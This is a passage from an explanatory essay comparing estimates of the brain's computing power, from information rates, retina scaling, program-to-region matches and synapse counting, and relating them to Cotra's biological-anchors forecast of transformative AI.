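The figure for the senses comes mostly from the eye. A cone, the type of light-sensitive cell people use in daylight, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye has about 6 million of them. Together they could transmit 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second.

This is the most the cones could transmit with ideal stimulation, which ordinary scenes rarely provide. The optic nerve carries much less. It has about a million fibres, which under strong stimulation average 50 spikes a second at about 2 bits a spike, or at most 10^8 bits per second in total. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a lower figure of about 10^7, which other researchers reached by recording from guinea pig retinas and scaling up to the human eye. Input therefore exceeds behavioural output by a factor of a million to a hundred million, depending on where one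 measures the input.

### Why the inner brain has so many neurons

Zheng and Meister can explain why the outer brain is large, because it has to process millions of signals at once, but they can't explain the size of the inner brain. The prefrontal cortex has about a billion neurons, yet a single cortical neuron firing a few times a second can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person's behaviour. They also point out that small circuits can do what looks like inner-brain work. A model with 2,000 simulated neurons reproduces many features of how macaques make simple visual decisions. A fruit fly can fly, find food by smell, court and fight with fewer than 200,000 neurons, about 1/5,000 of the number in the human prefrontal cortex.

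Zheng and Meister reject the explanation that neurons are unreliable and the brain therefore has to average over many of them or keep spares. A fibre in the optic nerve can signal the timing of an event to within a millisecond, and single neurons in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as well as the monkey can. The brain also seems to have few spares, since a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in one part of the visual field.

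Another answer is that the outer brain works in parallel and the inner brain does one thing at a time. The primary visual cortex has some 10,000 modules working side by side, while even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. This accounts for much of the difference in rates. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts at once. But it doesn't explain why they can't have even a few, since a brain with a billion prefrontal neurons ought to have room for several trains of thought. Psychologists often say that tasks compete for some limited resource, but Zheng and Meister found no convincing proposal for what that resource is.

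Evolution may explain why people think about one thing at a time. Early nervous systems probably steered an animal towards food or away from danger, and a body can only move in one direction at a time. If human thought reuses that machinery, it may have inherited the restriction. This still doesn't explain what the billion neurons are for.

The most important suggestion for hardware is that the neurons handle switching between tasks. A driver looks at the road, a mirror and the speedometer in quick succession, and each glance requires a different ten bits and a different use of them. Making tea involves 45 brief subtasks. Zheng and Meister speculate that the prefrontal cortex might contain thousands of small modules, each specialised for one such task, and that laboratory studies miss them because the animals repeat the same simple choice all day. They acknowledge that there is no evidence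 for this yet. If they are right, the size of the core depends on how many different things a person can do, however slowly they do each one, and a machine with the same range might also need a large core.

### What the ten bits leave out

The rate counts only choices that change the outcome of a task. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, uses the Rubik's cube to show how much this omits. To turn one face, a solver must position the fingers, steady the grip, coordinate many muscles and correct the movement by touch and sight, but the rate counts only the choice of which face to turn. Jiang therefore finds the low figure less surprising than Zheng and Meister do. It describes the slowest and most compressed level of behaviour, and the body, the spinal cord and the cerebellum supply the remaining detail.

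Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, made a similar point to The New York Times (2024). He said the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, although he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". He and Andrew Pruszynski later argued in a published comment, which Xie and Alanwar summarise, that the unconscious control of movement accounts for most of a person's information throughput and engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

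The claim about neurons would mean that more than half of the brain's neurons serve input and output. It presumably relies on the cerebellum, which holds four fifths of the brain's neurons. But brain scans link most of the cerebellum to association cortex, so movement could account for most of the bits without using most of the neurons.

Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, offers a rough calculation of how much higher the rate would be. He takes 14 groups of joints, allows each only ten positions, and records them ten times a second. Describing a person's posture then takes 14 × log2 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second.

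This estimate treats the joints as independent and every position as equally likely, but a knee's position is fairly predictable from where it was a moment ago and what the hip is doing. In *MyoChallenge 2025* (2026), a study of simulated bodies with realistic muscles, 50 combinations of signals accounted for 95% of the variation in 292 control signals, though the study suggests that such figures understate how many signals good control uses. Ten positions per joint is also very coarse, so a finer measurement would raise the number again. Counting posture shrinks the gap about fiftyfold, but even 465 bits per second is about two million times less than 10^9.

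The measured rate also depends on the equipment. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that people pointed at targets at about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse, and at 0.3 to 0.5 with a brain-computer interface, a device that turns electrical signals from the user's head into commands. The interface, rather than slower thinking, presumably explains most of this more than tenfold difference. The rate also depends on which mental process is measured. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, measured only the process that selects which information gets priority, and estimated its capacity at 3 to 4 bits per second.

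Jiang notes that the existing estimates all come from people using their natural bodies on fixed tasks, so people might still form plans and ideas internally at a faster rate. The cube and card results make a much faster rate unlikely for taking in and memorising facts, but they don't measure how fast someone silently weighs options before announcing one.

### From bits to operations

The number of bits in a decision doesn't measure how much computation went into it, so the ratio of output to input rates is not a sound estimate of the core share. Using it that way would imply that thinking takes only 10^7 FLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain multiplied by 10 ÷ 10^9), roughly the power of a desktop computer from the early 1990s.

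Chess shows that the information rate of an output doesn't measure the computing needed to produce it. A player with 32 legal moves conveys at most 5 bits by choosing one. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second, so in three minutes it examined 36 billion positions to produce those 5 bits. A program that picked a legal move by doing simple arithmetic on the position could convey just as many bits, but it would lose. A high rate doesn't require much computing either, since a cable can carry 10^9 bits per second without changing any of them.

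A person's output rate also doesn't measure how much thinking they did. A typist copying out a mathematical proof conveys about 10 bits per second. The mathematician who spent a year finding the proof conveyed the same text at a tiny fraction of that rate, but did far more thinking. The typist's rate is low partly because the typist knows so much about English. A character conveys only 1 bit to someone who can predict English well, but nearly 5 bits to someone who knows only the alphabet.

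This makes the prefrontal cortex somewhat less puzzling. The 2,000-neuron model makes simple visual decisions, and neither it nor a fly can do work such as drafting a contract. Zheng and Meister also mention AlexNet, an image-recognition network with 650,000 artificial neurons that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, which conveys about 10 bits per photograph. These examples show that some tasks with a low output rate need few neurons. They don't show this for planning or proof, where a short answer can depend on a long search and a great deal of knowledge. The number of neurons in a network also differs from the number of operations it performs. If a network with the same 1,000 categories uses 10^10 operations per picture, the figure Carlsmith works with, it uses about a billion operations per bit.

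### What the rates do limit

Text carries at most a few tens of bits per second between a person and a machine, so a machine that works through text doesn't need a channel with the capacity of an optic nerve. This supports leaving the eye and the earliest stages of vision out of a hardware estimate for desk work. How much hardware that saves depends on how much of the brain those stages occupy, which information rates don't measure.

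These rates may also limit how much a person can learn. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits per second continuously for 100 years would acquire 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Specifying the strength of all the brain's synapses would take about 5 × 10^14 bits. Turing's range for the brain's storage, 10^10 to 10^15 bits, includes both figures. A machine built to the lower figure would need very little memory, but that figure leaves out anything people learn through their senses but can't report.

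Zheng and Meister think this unreported learning is tiny. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Learning that edges fall within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180 takes only about 2 bits. Learning to recognise faces or ride a bicycle presumably takes a lot more. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, counts the raw input instead. Xie and Alanwar cite his estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets, though nobody knows how much of that leaves a lasting trace.

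Caltech's announcement of the work, *Thinking Slowly*, says that a third of the brain's neurons are in the cortex and serve high-level thinking. The information rates don't imply a core share of a third or any other fraction, and by Herculano-Houzel's count the whole cortex has only a fifth of the neurons. Zheng and Meister put about a billion neurons each in the primary visual cortex, their example of the outer brain, and the prefrontal cortex, their example of the inner brain. Comparing only these two areas by neuron count would give a core share of a half, even though the information rates of the outer and inner brain differ by a factor of millions.

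## Estimates that match one part of the brain to a computer program

A program's operation count, unlike an information rate, shows how much computing a task takes. An estimator can then scale that count up from the part of the brain that does the same task to the whole brain. Hans Moravec did this with the retina in the 1980s, and others have since tried it with image recognition, speech recognition, translation and language models. Their estimates for the whole brain range from 10^12 to 10^20 operations per second. Disagreement about the size of the parts explains only some of that range.

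### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec came to the question through robots. In the early 1970s he was programming a computer to do simple stereoscopic vision, and the machine was far too slow to do even that in real time. He wanted to know how much faster it would have to be to do everything a brain does. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, reaches an answer in four steps:

- The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each one signals differences in brightness, across space or over time, in its own patch of the image, so one image amounts to a million detections of an edge or a movement.
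- A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, or 10^8 for a whole image.
- The retina handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes 10^9 instructions per second.
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions per second.

An instruction isn't quite the same as a floating-point operation, but the difference is small next to the other uncertainties.

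The last step scales the retina estimate up to the whole brain by volume. Moravec also puts the retina at 10^8 neurons and the brain at 10^11, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling the same retina estimate by neuron count would give 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of his published figure.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that he himself had at first scaled up by neuron count, in the mid-1980s, and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The earlier figure is ten times what his 1998 neuron counts imply, possibly because he had left out the retina's light-sensitive cells, which make up most of the 10^8.

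Carlsmith collected ratios for other units as well. Applied to Moravec's 10^9 for the retina, they give:

| Unit | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

The range for volume is wide because people disagree about the size of the retina. Moravec describes it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer whose figures Carlsmith cites, gives it an area of 25 square centimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, for a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. By Sarpeshkar's figures, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's estimate falls to 4 × 10^12 even when still scaled by volume.

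Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the rest of the brain differ in structure and face different physical constraints. He preferred to scale by the number of neurons. Moravec replied that evolution can produce either two small neurons or one big one with about the same energy and materials, so a count of neurons exaggerates the retina's share. His argument is reasonable if computing power is roughly proportional to the energy and materials used. But it could equally support scaling by energy use, which gives a figure 25 times lower than his.

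The choice between neurons and volume matters for forecasts, though less than the hundredfold difference might suggest. When Moravec first wrote about this, in 1974, the cost of transistors had been falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, switching from neurons to volume delays affordable human-level hardware by ten years. His own forecast hardly moved when he made that switch. With a requirement of 10^13, he had predicted that a $10,000 computer would be powerful enough by about 2020 or 2030. With 10^14, he predicted that a $1,000 computer would be powerful enough by about 2030, because the price of computing had started to fall faster between the two predictions.

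Moravec's estimate also assumes very efficient software. It allows 10^14 instructions per second for 10^11 neurons, or 1,000 instructions per neuron each second. He says this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He had in mind programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without simulating each one.

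### How much the retina does

The steps before the last one are uncertain too. Ten images a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames, but they can still see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light.

Researchers can now estimate how much computation a fuller match would take, because they have trained neural networks to predict how ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, respond to natural scenes. Carlsmith examined two of these networks. The one by Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicts the responses of salamander cells and needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, while the one by Batty and colleagues predicts those of primate cells and needs about 10^8. Moravec's figures work out to only 1,000 instructions per second per cell. For a million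 cells, the networks need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and scaling up to the whole brain gives estimates from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

These totals are probably too high. The networks have to predict when each cell will fire, whereas Moravec's program only has to find edges and movements, which may be all that a robot needs. The salamander network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict 2,500 cells from a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. With half as much computing, an image-recognition network can identify the objects in ten colour pictures a second, each with about twenty times as many pixels. Doing this presumably requires finding edges.

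The computing needed per cell also depends on how many cells share the network. Most of the computing happens in the first layer, which has to run no matter how many cells the later layers predict. With 5 to 15 cells, as in a typical experiment, the network needs about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell, 200 times the figure Carlsmith used. He was unsure how many cells to assume, and treated the results as only weak evidence that the brain needs more computing than his main estimates suggest.

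It isn't clear whether the retina does more or less computing for its size than the rest of the brain. Most of the brain learns more and has denser connections than the retina, which suggests that the retina does less. Moravec thought it might do more, because vision matters so much for survival that natural selection would have strongly favored improvements to it.

### Drexler's comparisons

Eric Drexler applied the method to several tasks in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He wanted to know whether a 10^15 FLOP/s computer, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, has more computing power than a brain. For each task, he took a program that did it about as well as people, noted how much computing power it used to work at human speed, and guessed what share of the brain's activity the same task would require.

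Baidu's Deep Speech 2, for instance, turns speech into text using about 10^9 FLOP/s. Drexler supposed that the relevant cortex is at least 1% of the brain and that a tenth of it would be enough to match the program. The program would then correspond to 10^-3 of the brain, which would imply 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. If the true share is ten times larger or smaller, the estimate becomes 10^11 or 10^13 FLOP/s, respectively.

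| Task | Program, FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain | Implied whole brain, FLOP/s | Share at which the brain would do 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 10^-3 | 10^12 | 10^-6 |
| Recognising images, ten a second | 10^10 | 10^-3 | 10^13 | 10^-5 |
| Translating a sentence a second | 10^11 | 10^-2 | 10^13 | 10^-4 |

The last column shows why Drexler was fairly confident. For the brain to match the $150,000 computer, speech recognition would have to take only a millionth of the brain's activity, and translation only a ten-thousandth. He didn't claim to know the shares accurately, and he invited readers to substitute their own. But he thought it would be hard to argue, for example, that early visual processing of the kind an image-recognition network does takes less than a thousandth or more than a tenth of the brain's activity.

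He also used Moravec's 10^14 as a check, but lowered it to less than 10^13 because a given volume of brain is presumably less active than the same volume of working retina. By his comparisons, the computer has between ten and a thousand times the brain's power, and he concluded that it probably equals or exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity". AI Impacts (2015) surveyed published estimates, which run from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, and summarised his result as less than 10^15.

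More accurate anatomical figures would slightly strengthen this conclusion. Drexler assumed that visual cortex is at least 10% of the brain, but on Van Essen's map, vision takes up 27% of the cortical surface and hearing 8%. If the brain's computing were proportional to cortical surface area, the image comparison would imply about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain instead of 10^13, and the speech comparison about 10^11 instead of 10^12.

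Drexler's guess about how much of that tissue would be enough is much harder to check. He supposed that 1% of visual cortex would be enough to recognise images and 10% of the relevant cortex enough to recognise speech, and nobody has measured either share. The three comparisons agree partly because he chose all the shares, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be.

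He may have been cautious in mostly ignoring that the brain uses some tissue much more than other tissue for any given task. He compares this uneven use to a mixture of experts, a type of neural network that sends each input to only a few of its many parts. Such a network can have a hundred to a thousand times the capacity of an ordinary one with little increase in computing. If the brain works in a similar way, its computing power at any moment is smaller than its number of synapses suggests.

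### Image recognition and the visual cortex

Carlsmith gave the same kind of comparison much less weight. He chose EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses include the right answer about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person's. It uses 10^9 operations per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and running the network at that speed would take 10^10 FLOP/s, the same as in Drexler's example.

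There is some evidence that such networks resemble the visual system. Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to lines and edges at particular angles, and so do units in the networks' early layers, although nobody programmed them to. A network trained only to sort pictures can help predict how a monkey's neurons will respond to a new picture. In V1, these predictions account for about half of the variation in firing that the picture could explain.

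However, much of the variation has nothing to do with the picture. Santiago Cadena and his colleagues recorded from 307 V1 neurons in monkeys. The picture explained more than 15% of the variation in only about half of these neurons, and within that half the average was about 28%. Multiplying a half by 28% and by another half gives 7%, which Carlsmith offers as a loose lower limit on the share of V1's activity that the networks capture. Even this figure wrongly treats variation in activity as a measure of computing.

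V1 also does things that the networks don't do. It fills in the intermediate positions when a person sees two flashing images as one moving object. In mice, its response to a picture depends on where the animal thinks it is in a maze. Its neurons keep learning, while an ordinary image-recognition network stops changing once its training ends. Vision as a whole also lets people perceive a three-dimensional world and move around in it, which is much more than labeling images.

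The networks weren't as good as people even at naming objects. When researchers tested them on photographs of household objects in unusual positions, their accuracy dropped by 40 to 45 percentage points, although later networks recovered much of the loss. They chose among 1,000 categories, while people can probably recognise more than 10,000, including things as specific as their own coffee mug. (The networks did have some advantages. They beat people at identifying undistorted pictures that appeared for only a fifth of a second, and they knew more breeds of dog.)

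Carlsmith used this evidence to make two guesses. The first is the fraction of the visual system's capacity used for this kind of recognition. His lowest value is 1% of V1, his highest is 10% of the whole visual cortex, and his rough middle is 1% of the visual cortex. The second is how much more computing a network would need to be as good as a person. The totals he reports imply a factor of ten in his low-end case and a thousand in his high-end case. His resulting estimate for the whole brain is 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Because it depends on so much guesswork, he took it only as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

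The estimate also depends on the choice of network. A forecaster who published a similar estimate online used CoAtNet-7, a later and more accurate network that needs 2.6 × 10^12 operations per picture, 2,600 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. At ten pictures a second, it uses 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The forecaster matched it to all of V1, which is about 1% of the brain by volume and 0.3% by neurons. Scaling up by volume gives an estimate of 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and scaling up by number of neurons gives about 9 × 10^15.

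After collecting most of the data, the forecaster realised that the visual cortex does far more than recognise still pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, and that no program did all of V1's work. Hearing looked like an alternative, but the figures were harder to find, and speech recognition at the time still couldn't follow one voice in a noisy room as well as a person can. The forecaster posted the estimate anyway, but withdrew its main assumption.

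### A wrong share and an incomplete program

Errors about anatomy and errors about what the program does are easy to confuse, because both change the number an estimator divides by. Writing them separately gives:

whole brain = computation of the program ÷ (region's share of the brain × fraction of the region's work that the program does)

Suppose a program uses 10^10 FLOP/s, the region is 1% of the brain, and the program does a tenth of the region's work. The estimate for the whole brain is then 10^13 FLOP/s. If the region is 0.3% of the brain instead, the estimate rises to about 3 × 10^13. If the region is 1% but the program does only a thousandth of its work, the estimate is 10^15.

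The CoAtNet-7 estimate left out the second fraction, which amounts to setting it at 100% and makes the result too low whenever the program does less than the region. An error in the region's share of the brain can make the result too high or too low. Drexler combines the two fractions in a single guess of 10^-3, so readers who disagree with it have to work out whether they disagree about the size of the cortex or about how much of its work the program does.

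Anatomists can measure a region's share of the brain once they agree on a unit. Carlsmith puts V1 at 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons, and a careful count could narrow that range. The fraction of a region's work that a program does is much less certain and may not have a definite value. Carlsmith compares estimating it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" It is unclear what would make any number right, though someone might feel sure that the answer is at least a millionth. This is a serious objection to Drexler's argument, which depends on readers finding an answer of one millionth absurd.

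These estimates are more reliable when the program and the brain region do nearly the same job. The retina is probably the closest case, since neuroscientists can list much of what it does and record everything it sends to the brain. But it is so small that estimators have to multiply its figure by anything from a thousand to a million to cover the whole brain. Visual cortex is large enough to represent the rest of the brain better, so scaling up matters less, but nobody can say what fraction of its work a program does.

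The estimate also depends on the kind of task. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a computer about one operation. If a person needs five minutes and a tenth of the brain to do it, the formula implies that a whole brain performs one operation every thirty seconds. The method fails here because human brains didn't evolve to do long multiplication and are very inefficient at it. Carlsmith considers vision a fairer test, since animals have always needed to spot food and predators. Moravec made the related point, now called Moravec's paradox, that seeing and moving are harder for computers than the reasoning people find difficult.

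This limits what estimates from vision can tell us about desk work. The brain tissue a person uses to draft a contract may be as badly suited to that task as it is to arithmetic. If so, a program could draft the contract with much less computing than the tissue's size suggests, even if the estimate for the whole brain were correct.

### Language models and the language areas

Matching a program to the part of the brain that handles language requires less of this extrapolation, because language belongs to the core. Drexler's translation example was an early attempt, but it used a narrow system with a very limited grasp of meaning. Language models can do much more, and in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* he admits that they turned out very different from anything he had anticipated.

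Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, compared the brain's language areas with the largest language models of 2022. He estimated that these areas make up roughly 6% of the cortex and contain 400 to 700 million neurons. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, that is 400 to 700 billion synapses. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. If one parameter does about as much as one synapse, PaLM was about the size of the language areas, and Millidge thought its abilities were roughly what one would expect at that size.

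The match depends on low counts of neurons and synapses. Six per cent of the cortex's 16 billion neurons is closer to a billion, and cortical neurons have between 7,000 and 17,500 synapses each. Those numbers give the language areas between 7 and 17 trillion synapses, about 12 to 31 times PaLM's parameter count.

He made similar comparisons for hearing and vision, with very different results. The last column below shows each program scaled up to the whole cortex.

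| Function | Share of cortex | Program | Parameters | Implied parameters for the whole cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 6% | PaLM | 540 billion | 9 trillion |
| Hearing | 7% | Whisper, which transcribes speech | 1.2 billion | 17 billion |
| Vision | 30% | Stable Diffusion, which generates images | 0.9 billion | 3 billion |

The results differ by a factor of 3,000, even though all three programs do their own tasks impressively well. Millidge suggested two explanations. Image networks need fewer parameters because they apply the same ones at many points in the picture, which the brain can't do with its synapses. Visual cortex may also have a much harder job, closer to interpreting and predicting continuous video than to producing a single picture. The first explanation would make parameters a poor unit for comparing programs with brains. The second would mean that the image program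 does only a small fraction of the region's work. The anatomical shares could still be correct under either explanation.

Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes, who both write about brains and AI, compared operations instead of parameters. Byrnes guessed that two passes through GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, achieve about as much useful thinking as the brain's language areas do in 0.3 seconds. He assumed the language areas are about a tenth of the cortex, and estimated that GPT-3 uses a tenth as many operations as those areas. Cannell estimated about 8 × 10^11 operations for the two passes and between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 for the language areas, and concluded that the two amounts were equal within the uncertainty.

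They disagreed more about whether the model and the tissue compute the same thing. Cannell said they mostly do, though on very different hardware, because predicting language determines the solution. He pointed to experiments in which the internal activity of language models predicts brain activity in people taking in language. In one experiment, the order of the layers in a version of GPT-2 matched the order in which activity unfolded in the brain's language areas after each word.

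Byrnes thought that experiments like these could easily mislead. He imagined that the visual cortex is a convolutional network, which applies the same parameters across a picture, but that scientists have invented only a simpler kind, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They would compare the simpler network with the brain, find similar features in similar layers, and wrongly conclude that the brain uses their design. The difference would show up elsewhere, for instance in how many examples each needs in order to learn. The researchers who studied GPT-2 also noticed extra brain activity when people heard surprising words, and found no counterpart in the model.

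Language models need far more examples than people. By Cannell's figures, GPT-3 trained on nearly a thousand times as much language as a person takes in. He argues that a brain can add synapses more easily than it can get more experience, so it makes up for limited experience with a much larger network that learns more from each sentence. Byrnes doubted that this accounts for the number of synapses. If Cannell is right, the language areas have many synapses because they had to learn from so little language, and a machine with plenty of text can do the same work with fewer parameters.

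A hardware estimate requires only that the brain region and the program do the same job about equally well, not that they work in the same way. Even in Cannell's view, GPT-3 matches only the language areas, and he said that enlarging it would no more produce general intelligence than enlarging those areas would. The match has since become harder to define because language models now do arithmetic and write software, which people do mostly with the multiple-demand network. The language areas alone are therefore too small a match. Adding the multiple-demand network would raise the matched share of the cortex from about 6% to about 21% and divide the whole-brain estimate by three and a half.

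Starting from language also means less extrapolation to reach the core. Suppose the language areas do as much as two passes of GPT-3 every 0.3 seconds, or about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and that they are 6% of the cortex. A core made up of the language areas and the multiple-demand network would then need about 10^13 FLOP/s. The broad core on Van Essen's map, 51% of the cortex, would need two to three times that. Disagreement about the size of the core therefore matters less here than doubt about how well GPT-3 matches the language areas. If GPT-3 did only a tenth of what they do, both figures would be ten times too low.

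## Estimates that start from the whole brain and subtract

An estimator can avoid guessing how much of the visual cortex's work a program does by counting the brain's signals, allowing some arithmetic for each, and subtracting whatever an AI wouldn't need. Forecasters have worked much harder on the counting than on the subtraction. Carlsmith subtracts nothing, and the best-known forecast built on his figures, by Ajeya Cotra, has no separate step for it. Steven Byrnes, who thinks a gaming PC may be enough to run a human-level AI, subtracts about half.

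### Counting signals

Carlsmith calls his main approach the mechanistic method. Most of it comes down to one multiplication:

operations per second = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × operations per spike

He assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. He chose that rate mainly because spikes use so much energy. Lennie's energy budget for the cortex allows an average of 0.16 spikes per second, and only 0.94 even if every assumption understates the energy a spike uses. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Many older estimates assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second, which alone would make his estimate 10 to 1,000 times larger.

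The number of operations per spike depends on how much detail matters. In the simplest model, a spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can represent with one addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations to cover complications. For example, a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations for this.

Multiplying the low values gives 10^14 × 0.1 × 1, or 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high values gives 10^15 × 1 × 100, or 10^17. Values from the middle of each range (3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 operations per spike) give about 10^15, which is also Carlsmith's best guess. *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on Cotra's forecast, explains the same figure as 10^15 synapses, one spike per second and one operation per spike. Two people who both estimate 10^15 may therefore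 disagree about the number of synapses, the spike rate and the operations per spike.

A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but they can still add significantly to the computation because each neuron may need updating every millisecond, while a synapse needs updating only when a spike arrives. For 10^11 neurons, Carlsmith gets 10^13 FLOP/s with the simple units of artificial neural networks, 10^15 with a compact spiking model by Eugene Izhikevich, and 10^17 with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane. He guesses that learning fits within the same range and that the brain's other signals, such as slowly diffusing chemicals, add little. His overall range is therefore 10^13 to 10^17, though he admits that his low and high values are "neither principled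 nor fully independent".

The true requirement could be well above this range. A computer that had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. A neuron's branches may also do a lot of computing. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed a network with seven layers. Carlsmith calculates that this network uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 2 × 10^21 for a whole brain of such neurons. When Beniaguev's team removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulation, a much smaller network was enough.

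Carlsmith finds this suggestive but gives it limited weight. Beniaguev's team thought a smaller network might also work. Even if predicting a neuron takes a large network, it doesn't follow that the neuron can do everything the network can, any more than a hurricane can do the work of the supercomputer that predicts it.

The range could also be far too high. A V100, a graphics chip from 2017, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and assumed one operation per transistor per tick would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 it actually performs. Counting neurons may overstate the brain's useful computation in a similar way. In local networks of thousands of neurons, activity seems to vary along only about ten independent dimensions, so a program might reproduce what a group does without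 tracking each neuron. Carlsmith writes that with more time, he would have looked into this possibility first.

### Taking out the cerebellum

Carlsmith asks whether his budget needs to cover the whole brain. The cerebellum is the obvious candidate for removal, since it holds 80% of the brain's neurons. He decides against cutting the budget by that much because the cerebellum's share of the brain's mass, energy use and synapses is much smaller. He also wants a figure that covers everything a brain can do, and he suspects that neurosurgery and calligraphy depend on the cerebellum.

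The argument from calligraphy doesn't apply to a machine that works through text, and the argument from synapses applies to only part of his budget. Removing the cerebellum eliminates about 1% of the synapses and, if neurons fire at similar rates throughout the brain, about 1% of the operations for spikes arriving at them. The budget for deciding when neurons fire depends on the number of neurons, so it falls by 80%. If each part starts at 10^15 FLOP/s, the total drops from 2 × 10^15 to about 1.2 × 10^15. This 40% saving is much larger than you would expect from the synapse count alone, but it is less than a factor of two.

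Removing sensory and motor cortex as well would cut the estimate by roughly another half, going by Van Essen's map. Cutting it by a factor of ten or more requires a much stronger assumption, such as the core of 1% to 10% that the 2026 paper on digital minds implied.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The figures so far are for running a finished system. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, uses them to estimate the cost of training transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to the report, explains that Cotra treats computing as a key bottleneck so that the forecast can follow one measurable quantity. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes the method as estimating what it would cost to train a model "as big as a human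 brain" on the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody could afford it.

Cotra started from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised it about tenfold, to 10^16, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than evolution's. This single adjustment covers every difference between a brain and a machine that affects the size of the model, with no separate entry for vision, movement or other functions that an AI might do without. Someone who thinks the core is a tenth of the brain could account for that in the framework only by lowering the model's size, and a tenfold cut would cancel Cotra's increase.

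She then used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computation training would take. A smaller core affects them differently.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Effect of a core share of 0.1 on training computation |
|---|---|---|
| What a brain computes from birth to adulthood | 5% | Falls tenfold |
| A neural network of about the brain's size, which needs more examples the larger it is | 65% | Falls up to a hundredfold |
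| A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | Falls tenfold |
| All the computing that animals' nervous systems did during evolution | 10% | Hardly changes |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that all the anchors are too low. The lifetime anchor assumes that a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for about 10^9 seconds, the time it takes a person to reach age 32. That gives 10^24 operations, before any allowance for engineers' inefficiency. The evolution anchor is about 10^41 operations. Most of them took place in vast numbers of tiny, worm-like animals, so the share of the human brain that serves input and output makes no difference to the total.

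For the neural-network anchor, Cotra multiplied the model's computation per second by the number of training examples and by the length of each example. The length is how long a model must act before it receives feedback on its performance. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. An example that lasts a year takes about thirty million times as much computation as one that lasts a second, and no plausible core share comes close to offsetting that difference.

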